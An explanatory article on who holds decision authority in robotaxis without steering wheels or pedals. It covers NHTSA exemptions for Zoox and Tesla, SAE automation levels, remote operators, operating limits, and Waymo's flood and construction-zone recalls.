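# Who holds operational authority in an autonomous vehicle without manual controls

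## Vehicles without manual controls and the terms used to describe them

An autonomous vehicle without manual controls is a road vehicle that has no steering wheel, pedals or other onboard controls that a person could use to drive it. An automated driving system (ADS) drives it instead. Engineering standards use this term for the hardware and software that together steer, brake, accelerate and monitor the road while the system is running. The best-known vehicles of this kind are robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver.

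In a conventional car, the person behind the wheel can overrule the electronics by steering or braking, however much of the driving is automated. A purpose-built robotaxi has no steering wheel, so a passenger cannot take over if it stops in the middle of a junction or hesitates at a closed lane. The decision then rests with the driving system, the makers who set its limits before the trip, an employee monitoring remotely, or a police officer at the scene. Operational authority concerns which decisions each of them may make and whose decision prevails when they disagree.

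### Controls that are absent and controls that are off limits

Amazon-owned Zoox built its robotaxi from scratch. *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a vehicle with no steering wheel or gas pedal. Its seats face each other, and it can travel in either direction without turning around. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, also has no wheel, pedals or mirrors. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, says more narrowly that the cars lack "permanently attached" controls, which does not rule out controls that staff could plug in.

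Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, adds its driving system to existing car models. The cars keep their steering wheel and pedals, but passengers may not use them. For riders, this is much the same as being in a Zoox, which has no wheel. But Waymo can lift its own ban and send an employee to drive the car away, which would be impossible in a vehicle without a wheel. In the United States, robotaxis with a wheel that passengers may not use are also much more common than those without one. La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* put Waymo's fleet at almost 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities and Zoox's at about 100. Tesla runs both kinds. Its Model Y robotaxis have a wheel and pedals and its Cybercab does not, as Outlook Business reported in *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

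Many ordinary cars now steer and brake themselves on a motorway while the driver supervises or waits for a request to resume driving. These cars differ from vehicles without manual controls because the driver can take over, so the person in the driver's seat still has final authority.

### US rules on missing controls

NHTSA maintains the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which were written on the assumption that a human would be driving. Under the brake standard, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," as Chemical Facility Security News quotes it in *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026). NHTSA has confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Trucks, Parts, Service in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the standards without advance approval,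 and they can apply for an exemption for a vehicle that does not comply.

Zoox first certified its robotaxi as compliant, but NHTSA disagreed. In a letter to the regulator, Zoox defended its certification as a reasonable reading of the standards, while acknowledging NHTSA's position that even a vehicle meant only for automated driving must have hand and foot controls. In August 2025 the company applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards, covering defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection. Zoox said in the application, summarised in the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), that the vehicle had no brake pedal because it was designed never to have a human driver.

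NHTSA announced its approval of Zoox's exemption on 30 July 2026. It granted the exemption because it found that compliance with the standards would stop Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets them all (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and lets Zoox charge for rides. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gave a ceiling of 2,500 vehicles over the two years, but the regulator's own statement, quoted by Just Auto, allows up to 2,500 "annually for two years", or as many as 5,000 in all.

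According to Carrier Management (2026), the exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, bars it from selling the vehicles to the public, and requires its remote operators (the staff who help the vehicles from a distance) to work in the United States. NHTSA also keeps some control over how Zoox operates. It can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems, and it issues Operational Authorizations, which it may widen as the technology matures.

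Federal approval did not let Zoox charge for rides in every city. The company planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August. InsideEVs noted that in California it also needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission. According to La Nación, Zoox still could not charge in San Francisco in October. The rides it began in Santa Monica in November 2026 were for employees and their friends and families.

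Tesla took the route that had failed for Zoox, certifying the Cybercab as compliant with every applicable standard, and began service on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, partly to examine how far Tesla had relied on its own decision that certain standards do not apply to the car. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, has said that the yearly cap of 2,500 would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, sees no reasonable way to interpret the standards so that the car complies. If NHTSA reads the standards as it did in Zoox's case, Brooks is probably right, at least until the standards change. The fleet is growing, and Tesla Mag, in *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026), counted 463 Cybercabs on the Texas register of autonomous vehicles on 25 October.

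NHTSA is rewriting the standards one at a time. On 26 June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles that only a driving system will ever drive. The proposal would leave stopping distances unchanged and keep every existing requirement for automated vehicles that still have manual controls. After a law firm asked for more time, the agency extended the comment deadline from 27 July to 26 August (The Brake Report, 2026). Until a final rule appears, the existing foot-control requirement remains in force. In late October NHTSA also proposed to stop requiring manual turn-signal and hazard-light controls in these vehicles and to permit cyan lamps that show other road users when a driving system is at work, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. An earlier proposal, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102*, would remove the gear-position display.

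The future of the steering wheel requirement is less clear than that of the pedal requirement. DeMattia's *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis* quotes Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, as saying in July 2026 that for a vehicle with no human operator "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". Axios's *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) described wheels as "still required for now" and possibly next in line. But judging by their titles, none of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption is about steering, and Transport Topics (2026) found it unclear whether the regulator planned to adjust the rules on wheels. Morrison's view does not seem to have become a formal proposal. The October text changes only the lighting standard, not those on mirrors, controls or the driver's airbag. General Motors gave up its wheel-less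 Origin shuttle in 2024, partly because of similar uncertainty about what regulators would accept.

### Sense, plan, act

With no driver on board, most of the decisions on a trip come from software. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving system into three stages, *sense*, *plan* and *act*, based on a common model of human information processing. The stages contain six software modules, each of which passes its output to the next.

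Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. The perception module determines the vehicle's position and heading, then groups the data into objects and identifies each one, such as a cyclist, a kerb or a parked van. A prediction module estimates where each moving object will be over the next few moments.

The system first computes a route from origin to destination, much as a satnav does. During the trip, it repeatedly plans the next short stretch. The behaviour module picks an action from a set that engineers defined in advance, such as waiting behind a van or overtaking it. If the action is to overtake, the path module draws a specific line around the van that avoids a collision, and the trajectory module adds the speeds at which the vehicle will follow that line.

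In the act stage, a control module keeps the vehicle on the planned trajectory by sending commands to the actuators, the devices that move the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

Faults at different stages can look the same to a passenger. A vehicle that stops on an empty street may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, or it may have recognised everything correctly but found no path that its rules permit. A remote operator could tell the system that the object is a shadow in the first case, or approve a way round in the second. Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting a vehicle from driving it remotely by the stage at which the vehicle processes the operator's input. The operator is driving only when the vehicle processes that input at the act stage.

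### The driving task, fallback and the levels of automation

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International and usually cited as J3016. The terms also appear in official decisions. NHTSA adopted several of them by reference in a letter to Zoox about an earlier exemption, which covered demonstration rides.

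The *driving task* (in the standard, the dynamic driving task) is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, detecting, classifying and responding to what is on the road, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, signals and horn. It excludes choosing where and when to go, so a robotaxi passenger who types in an address is not performing the driving task.

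*Fallback* is the response when the driving system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of the field, stresses that driving and fallback are separate functions. A system may be able to perform the whole driving task on a clear road but be unable to perform the fallback when a sensor fails.

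SAE's six levels of automation turn on who has which of these functions. At Levels 0 to 2 a human performs at least part of the driving task, if only by watching the road. From Level 3 upward the driving system performs all of it while engaged:

- At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system asks.
- At Level 4 the system performs the fallback as well, within its operating limits, and no person needs to respond.
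- At Level 5 it does the same without such limits, wherever a human driver could reasonably drive.

To qualify as Level 4, the standard requires a system to reach a safe stop by itself in every circumstance within its operating limits that calls for one. A system that can pull over when there is an open shoulder but has to call on the driver when there is none is therefore still Level 3, even if it can stop safely on most roads. This limitation is tolerable in a car with a driver, but in a vehicle without a steering wheel, a request to take over on a bridge with no shoulder would go to passengers who have no means of driving. A vehicle that travels with nobody able to drive it must therefore be at Level 4 or above. The robotaxis now in service, which work only in certain areas, are Level 4 designs.

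SAE assigns a level according to the role each party is designed to play, regardless of what happens in practice. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, "Level 4" describes what the makers intend the system to do on its own and does not prove that it will manage a safe stop every time. The level also applies to the automated feature in use and does not indicate whether the vehicle has manual controls. A Waymo car with a steering wheel and a Zoox without one can be at the same level, and the difference matters only when someone wants to intervene.

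### One trip

Suppose a woman orders a robotaxi without manual controls to take her from her hotel to a railway station. Months earlier, engineers decided which streets and weather conditions the driving system may operate in. She chooses the destination, the company's dispatch software chooses the vehicle, and the driving system chooses the route.

A delivery van blocks a robotaxi's lane. The behaviour module compares waiting with overtaking. The prediction module's estimate for an oncoming car rules out overtaking for the next few seconds, so the robotaxi waits and then goes round the van. Nobody intervenes, and the passenger may not notice that a decision was needed.

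The vehicle next reaches a road crew, where a worker makes a gesture that the perception module cannot classify, so the vehicle stops and requests help. A remote operator looks at the camera images and reports that the worker is waving the vehicle through. The operator has decided what the gesture means, but the driving system still plans the path past the cones and brakes if someone steps out.

A vehicle without manual controls is half a mile from the station where its passenger is headed when a lidar unit fails. The driving system can no longer continue within its operating limits, so it begins the fallback. It can stop in its lane, at a bus stop just ahead, or on a side street that would take another twenty seconds to reach on degraded sensors. It selects the bus stop. The passenger would much rather continue for another minute, but she can only press the help button and ask. In a car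 with a driver on standby, the same failure would have triggered a request to take the wheel, and the driver would have chosen between the bus stop and the station.

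## What authority means and how it differs from control and responsibility

Authority over a decision means being entitled to make it. When a robotaxi pulled in at a bus stop after its lidar failed, its passenger had no authority over where it stopped, because the design gave that choice to the driving system. The system had that authority whether or not it was able to choose well. Control means actually moving the vehicle, and responsibility means answering for the result.

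### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

In an ordinary car, one person usually has ability, control, authority and responsibility, so drivers rarely need to tell them apart. In 2012, researchers working with HAVEit, a European project that developed prototype highly automated cars, defined the four separately for vehicles that a human and an automated system drive together. They define ability as having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. The means include resources such as time, so an expert driver with half a second's warning may lack the ability to avoid a crash. Control is the actual influence on what happens. Authority is what a party is allowed to do, and designers normally assign it before the trip. Responsibility is a duty assigned in advance, and its holder is accountable for it afterwards.

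A licensed driver riding in a Waymo car is able to drive it but has no authority to, because the company bars her from using the wheel. In a Zoox, which has no wheel, she has neither the ability nor the authority. The driving system controls the vehicle for nearly the whole trip, but nobody can fine or reprimand software. The HAVEit researchers therefore assign the machine's share of responsibility to the people and organisations behind it, though the law must still settle which of them is liable.

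They also distinguish authority to exercise control from authority to change who has it. In their prototype, the driver could switch between levels of automation at will, while the automated system could usually only suggest a switch. It could switch by itself in a few specified cases, such as emergency braking or when the driver ignored repeated requests to take over.

### Why the four should match

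According to the HAVEit researchers, nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A party should be responsible only for decisions it has the authority to make, and it should have authority only over decisions it can make well. Control should go to a party with enough ability and authority, and whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility.

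A company unfairly gives a remote operator responsibility without authority if it blames her for a collision when her software gave her no way to stop the car. It would also be unwise to authorize her to stop any of forty vehicles if she can watch only one at a time, because her authority would exceed her ability.

HAVEit deliberately made an exception to its own rule when a crash was so close that the driver could not react in time. The automated system took over, but the driver could still override it because the law required that. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, question the principle behind such laws, that "the human must have final authority over the automation", and argue that whether it is correct depends on the context. The principle seems even weaker for a vehicle without manual controls, where the only humans available are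 passengers who may never have learned to drive and staff who see the road through cameras.

Matching authority to ability is harder in practice, because somebody has to know how able each party is at that moment. A driving system that has overlooked a pedestrian can no longer drive safely there, but it may not detect the problem and so keeps full authority. One remedy is to tie authority to something engineers can measure. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) does this for logistics equipment from different makers, assigning decision authority according to how observable a machine's state is and how recent and consistent the available information about it is. A highly automated machine that reports only coarse information therefore ranks lower than its autonomy alone would suggest.

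By the same reasoning, a remote operator whose camera image has frozen should lose the power to approve a manoeuvre, however skilled she is. She may also misread a live image, so another safeguard is to let a second party stop the vehicle, even if that party would drive it less well.

### Six powers

Giving someone the power to stop a vehicle does not require giving them the power to drive it. Authority over a vehicle consists of several powers, which different parties can hold:

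- *Starting* a manoeuvre without asking anyone else.
- *Proposing* a manoeuvre for another party to accept or reject.
- *Permitting* a manoeuvre that would otherwise not go ahead.
- *Refusing* a manoeuvre that another party wants.
- *Stopping* the vehicle.
- *Taking over* the driving from whoever is doing it.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) separates these powers in its design for a driverless fleet. The remote operator first activates the driving system, which computes a path but does not move the vehicle until the operator gives a second go-ahead. During the trip, the operator can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. If the vehicle cannot continue by itself, the operator can suggest or approve another manoeuvre, drive the vehicle remotely or deactivate the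 driving system.

Wolf and colleagues use the term "remote intervention" for overriding the vehicle without driving or advising it, for example with an emergency stop button. They consider giving this power to the fleet manager as well, since a stop takes little time. But they doubt that someone watching a whole fleet would know enough about one vehicle's surroundings.

Different parties can also hold powers at different stages of a single decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. The model's four stages are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and engineers can automate each to a different degree. Shi and colleagues condense these stages into sense, plan and act.

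A robotaxi is stuck behind a broken-down lorry, and the only way round crosses a solid line. A remote operator studies images from the vehicle's cameras and concludes that the lorry will not move. The driving system proposes two paths and the operator permits one. The driving system then follows that path, braking if a cyclist appears. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement interactive path planning.

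The four stages show who does which part of the work, but not which assessment prevails when the operator and the system disagree. For example, the operator may be sure that the lorry has broken down while the perception module classifies it as traffic waiting at a light.

### Precedence and silence

Suppose the operator permits a path past the lorry and the driving system refuses it because its lidar has detected a cyclist alongside. Both are using powers they hold, so the design must specify which power takes precedence for each decision, as well as who holds it. Under German law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the remote operator releases or suggests, and may refuse one that would put someone at risk, so its refusal overrides the operator's permission. The same order applies in waypoint guidance, in which the operator clicks points on a map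 or camera image and the vehicle works out how to follow them. Majstorović and colleagues note that the vehicle "makes the final decision" there.

The order of authority changes when the remote operator is driving. Automatic emergency braking comes first, then the remote driver, then the driving system. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) gives a remote driver authority to overrule the driving system on steering and speed, while *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes vehicles in which automatic emergency braking overrides the remote driver. The two accounts are compatible because SAE's taxonomy does not count emergency braking as driving automation.

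Precedence can also shift gradually. In the shared-control designs that Majstorović and colleagues survey, the vehicle carries out the operator's commands unless it calculates that they would cause a collision or take it off the road. One of these designs continuously estimates the risk of the operator's steering and gives the automation more authority as the risk rises. That suits the matching principle, but it may leave the operator unsure how much effect her steering will have.

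Sometimes nobody answers at all. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or the connection may have dropped. The design must set how long the vehicle waits and what it does when the time is up, because the vehicle will do something in any case. Silence has a different effect in each of these designs:

| Situation | Effect of silence |
|---|---|
| The operator supplies the path a few metres at a time, in a system that Majstorović and colleagues describe | The vehicle stops at the end of the last stretch |
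| The vehicle has made a safe stop and awaits the operator, in Wolf and colleagues' framework | It stays where it is |
| The operator has stopped monitoring a vehicle in normal operation, in the same framework | It drives on |
| The HAVEit prototype asks its driver to take over | It keeps driving for a time, then makes a safe stop |

The HAVEit system gave up control only when it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or pedals. This guarded against the dangerous case in which each assumes the other is driving.

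A time limit can transfer authority without changing the formal ranking. If an operator has five seconds to reject a manoeuvre but needs twenty to understand the scene, the engineers who set the default have in effect made the decision for her. Wolf and colleagues give no figure for the required response time and say that developers must define it and test it in practice. Permission also needs a time limit, because permission to pass the lorry may be out of date thirty seconds later.

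### Three timescales

How long a vehicle can wait for an answer depends on the decision. Braking for a child who runs into the road has to begin within about a second, and even a driver at the wheel is barely fast enough. *Longitudinal driving*, a chapter of a TU Delft course text, cites field studies in which drivers took roughly 0.6 to 1.5 seconds to respond to an unexpected event. At 50 km/h a car travels between 8 and 21 metres in that time. A remote operator would also have to wait for the images to arrive and for the command to travel back. The authority to brake must therefore lie with an onboard system that can act without anyone's permission.

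A remote operator takes several seconds to choose a path round an obstacle. A moving vehicle can seldom wait that long, but it can stop to give the operator time to look. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the operator enters an alternative manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary.

Deciding whether to continue or end the trip can take minutes, long enough to consult a passenger or the fleet manager. Wolf and colleagues assign the fleet manager routes and schedules, but no safety-critical decisions.

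These decisions usually do not conflict. A passenger's choice of the station as her destination does not determine whether the vehicle brakes for a child, and braking does not cancel her trip. Conflicts arise when one command affects all three timescales. For example, "stop" can mean brake now, pull in at the next suitable place, or end the trip.

### An operator who can only press stop

Majstorović and colleagues mention a limited form of remote monitoring in which the operator can trigger emergency braking or a minimal risk manoeuvre but cannot otherwise influence the driving. Suppose an operator has only a stop button, which always overrides the driving system. She has final authority over whether the vehicle keeps moving, because her decision to stop prevails over the system's decision to continue. She has no authority over the vehicle's path, since she can prevent it from passing the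 lorry but cannot make it pass.

Her authority over where the vehicle stops depends on what the engineers have designed the button to do. If it triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving system selects the place. If it triggers emergency braking, she largely determines the place by when she presses it, and she may not realise that the vehicle is on a level crossing.

Authority also depends on who may restart the vehicle after someone stops it. If the driving system can set off again as soon as it calculates that the road is clear, the system has final authority over restarting. If a colleague of the person who stopped the vehicle has to release it first, the colleague has that authority.

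The vehicle keeps driving unless she presses the button, but not pressing it should not be taken as approval of everything the vehicle does. If a collision develops within half a second, she has the authority to prevent it but no time to act. Blaming her would hold her responsible for more than she could control.

### A passenger who presses stop in a motorway tunnel

A robotaxi is travelling through a motorway tunnel at 80 km/h when its passenger presses the stop button. The exit is two kilometres, or 90 seconds, ahead. The tunnel has no hard shoulder, and a lorry is close behind. Setting aside what regulations require of real stop buttons, the engineers could have designed this one to do either of two things.

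If the button stops the vehicle immediately, the passenger has final authority over whether and where it stops. She may not have seen the lorry, so she may have the authority to make this decision without the ability to make it well. If the button ends the trip at the next safe place, the vehicle drives out of the tunnel and pulls in beyond it. She then has final authority over ending the trip, and the driving system has final authority over the path and the stopping place. The system has not overruled her, but it may feel that way to her for 90 seconds. An announcement that the vehicle will stop outside the tunnel would help.

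Whether the second design is better depends on why she pressed the button. Suppose she can smell burning plastic under her seat, and the vehicle has no sensor that would detect the fire. She doesn't know about the lorry, which the driving system has data on, so neither she nor the system can make the whole decision well. A remote operator who could speak to her and see the camera images might be able to, but only if he answered within a few seconds.

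If he does not answer, the vehicle follows a default that engineers chose months earlier. Driving on is probably the better default, since a halt would leave the passenger on foot in moving traffic, next to a burning vehicle in an enclosed space. If the engineers added a separate fire button, the driving system could take the fire into account when choosing where to stop, and the passenger would not have to judge the traffic.

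## Operating limits set in advance

Engineers and regulators exercise authority over a trip in advance by setting operating limits, which bind the driving system and, in principle, the remote operator. If engineers have ruled out flooded roads, for example, the vehicle should not enter a flooded underpass, even if none of them is monitoring the trip.

### How engineers write and check the limits

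SAE's J3016 standard calls a driving system's operating limits its operational design domain (ODD). *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) quotes the standard's definition of an ODD as the conditions under which the system is "specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, a robotaxi might be limited to city streets with speed limits up to 70 km/h, by day or night, in weather no worse than moderate rain.

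The limits are defined by what the vehicle is designed to handle, so they don't cover every place it could drive. A robotaxi might get down a snowy street outside its limits without trouble, but nobody has designed it to do so reliably, or to stop safely there if a sensor fails.

ISO 34503, an international standard for writing operating limits, sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). It also distinguishes the conditions a vehicle can handle from its "target operational domain", the conditions it will meet where its owners want to run it. If a city floods every autumn, floods are part of the target domain even if the vehicles aren't designed to drive in them, so there must be some way to keep the vehicles out of the water.

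Engineers can build fixed limits into the map, so the driving system never plans a route along an excluded road. Rain, fog and roadworks change during a trip, so the vehicle has to detect them with its sensors or receive warnings from the company.

Under ISO 34503, a vehicle that reaches its operating limits must either begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. A vehicle without manual controls has no such person on board. Brettin and colleagues add a planned handover to a remote operator. They stress that a fallback should start while the vehicle is still within its limits, because engineers designed the manoeuvre for those conditions. They also consider a vehicle that fails to detect that it has reached its limits and keeps driving.

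An operating limit can cause problems even when the vehicle detects it. For example, if a system may operate only below 90% humidity and the humidity hovers around that value, the vehicle will repeatedly cross the limit. Engineers could prevent this by making it wait until humidity falls to, say, 85% before it resumes.

### A speed limit set by fog

Some limits depend on a combination of conditions. Suppose a driving system takes half a second to respond to an obstacle and then brakes at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance it covers while responding plus the distance it covers while braking:

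stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

| Speed | While responding | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 24 m | 31 m |
| 72 km/h | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 80 km/h | 11 m | 62 m | 73 m |

If fog prevents the vehicle from reliably detecting obstacles more than 60 metres away, it is outside its limits at 80 km/h because it could hit a stationary car before stopping. At 50 km/h it can stop with 29 metres to spare, so it can return to within its limits by slowing down, without ending the trip. Colwell and colleagues, whose work Brettin and colleagues review, proposed a similar response to a sensor fault that shortens detection range, in which the vehicle keeps driving but within a smaller set of conditions.

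If the fog arrives suddenly, the vehicle takes about a second to respond and slow from 80 to 72 km/h, and it is outside its limits during that second. J3016 allows such brief lapses when the environment changes quickly.

In practice 72 km/h would be too fast, since it leaves no margin and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. If detection fell to 30 metres, even 50 km/h would be slightly too fast. Slowing down on a motorway is also risky, because a driver coming up behind may not see the robotaxi in time. The calculation also depends on the vehicle being able to detect that its range has shrunk. A poorly designed system could register fog that hides a stopped lorry as an empty road.

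### Flooded roads and closed lanes

An operating limit protects people only if the vehicle acts on it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), records that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Floodwater swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

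The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" as an interim remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads that might flood, but this did not improve the vehicles' ability to judge water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

The interim remedy failed in Atlanta a month later. On 20 May an empty Waymo got stuck in a flood before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported. The flood also caught human drivers and submerged several ordinary cars. A limit based on forecasts cannot work for a flood that nobody has forecast. Waymo did not answer a reporter who asked how a vehicle would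 respond to a burst water main, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

Waymo has had similar trouble with motorway roadworks. In April 2026 its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, gives two possible causes: the system failed to recognise the zone, or it prioritised avoiding another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, recognised the zone from its signs and lights but could not steer away from it. He told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that the vehicle sped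 up.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the vehicle when it might be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, however, Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes eleven more times. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but the incidents led it to recall 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the remedy for now is to keep these vehicles off freeways.

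These failures are rare for a company that was providing over half a million trips a week by May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). But vehicles running the same software can make the same mistake together, as seven did on 18 May. In San Antonio, the vehicle detected the water, but its software still let it continue. Engineers therefore also have to specify what the vehicle must do when it detects a hazard, and test that it does so.

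### Who may change a restriction, and how quickly

People in the industry often use "ODD" for restrictions that come from different places:

| Restriction | What it settles | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Design limit | Where the driving system is built to work | The developer |
| Permitted area | Where the law allows the company to operate | The regulator, often at the company's request |
| Fleet order | Where the company will run vehicles today | The company's operations staff |

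In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo titled a map of its permitted territory "Operational Design Domain Map". But a permit does not change what a vehicle can do. Waymo's vehicles were just as capable after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026.

A robotaxi should drive only where the design, the permit and any current fleet order all allow it, so the developer, the regulator and the operations staff can each keep it off a road. After the California ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, so lifting the ban would not by itself return its vehicles to freeways there. California can declare temporary emergency zones that driverless vehicles must leave, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and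 Transit*.

Developers can narrow a design limit much faster than they can safely widen it. Waymo took less than a day to restrict its vehicles after the San Antonio flood, but more than five weeks to restore freeway service after the May incidents.

Permits follow the same pattern, with restrictions taking effect faster than expansions. The DMV imposed its freeway ban five days after the second of two incidents, which took place on 5 and 6 November according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved Waymo to serve more of California, including San Diego, and Waymo then asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The CPUC's disposition letter (2026) is dated 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

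Waymo must show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the freeway ban can be lifted. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the ban covers both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, but the company told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A company whose vehicles had no steering wheel would need modified vehicles to gather the same evidence.

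Fleet orders are the quickest to change. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in six southern cities because of floods and forecasts of more rain, and it had resumed in some of them by the time AccuWeather reported the pauses. On 18 November it suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced the fleet beforehand. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several robotaxis still got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic.

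A company that pauses service too early loses fares and leaves people without rides, but if it waits too long, its vehicles are still out in the storm, where stopping may cause other problems. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that during severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless vehicles pulled over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.

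### Remote operators and travel outside the limits

If a vehicle stops at the edge of its operating limits, a remote operator might see a way forward, but it is less clear whether she is allowed to send the vehicle that way. J3016 defines remote assistance as help for a driving system facing "a situation it cannot manage", but does not specify whether that situation lies inside the operating limits. Brettin and colleagues find that the standard does not directly address remote assistance or remote driving outside those limits.

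The gap matters most if the connection fails. Suppose an operator is guiding a vehicle through roadworks that its design excludes, and the link drops. Under J3016, leaving the limits normally triggers the fallback, but this vehicle had already left them. The standard treats a lost link separately, as a case for "failure mitigation" such as stopping in the lane. It distinguishes this from reaching a minimal risk condition and does not cover it further. The driving system therefore has to make a safe stop without the operator, in conditions it was not designed for.

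Brettin and colleagues see a dilemma here. If the roadworks lie within the limits, the driving system should not need help, and if they lie outside, the operator has no reliable backup. The first claim seems too strict, because engineers could design a system that can brake and stop safely among cones but cannot interpret a worker's wave. An operator who explains the wave does not take the vehicle outside its limits. The second claim is much harder to answer. Brettin and colleagues propose separate limits for remote operation, which extend only as far as the vehicle can still make a safe stop by itself.

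German law requires a driverless vehicle to recognise its limits and put itself into a minimal risk condition when it reaches them. Brettin and colleagues think this probably means stopping rather than continuing with an operator's help. A further regulation requires the remote operator to assess the situation after the stop.

An operator should be able to correct the driving system when it misjudges whether a limit applies. If it mistakes a shiny wet road for a flood, she can tell it that the road is passable. But if the road really is flooded, she should not send the vehicle in, even if other cars are getting through, because a camera image may not show how deep the water is or whether the road beneath it has washed away. In the software, she might make either decision by clicking the same "road clear" button. An operator authorized only to correct the system's mistakes could therefore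 override the limit itself, perhaps without noticing. A safer design would require her to state why the road is clear and reject her answer when data from other sensors contradicts it.

The case for an exception is strongest when the vehicle is already outside its limits and needs to get back. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in a Waymo that got stuck in water three times during the May storm, and she said a customer service agent twice had to reverse it out. It is unclear from her account whether the agent drove the vehicle or told the driving system to reverse. Either way, forbidding the move would have left her stuck in the water. Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone recall likewise included more remote assistance for vehicles that had already entered a zone.

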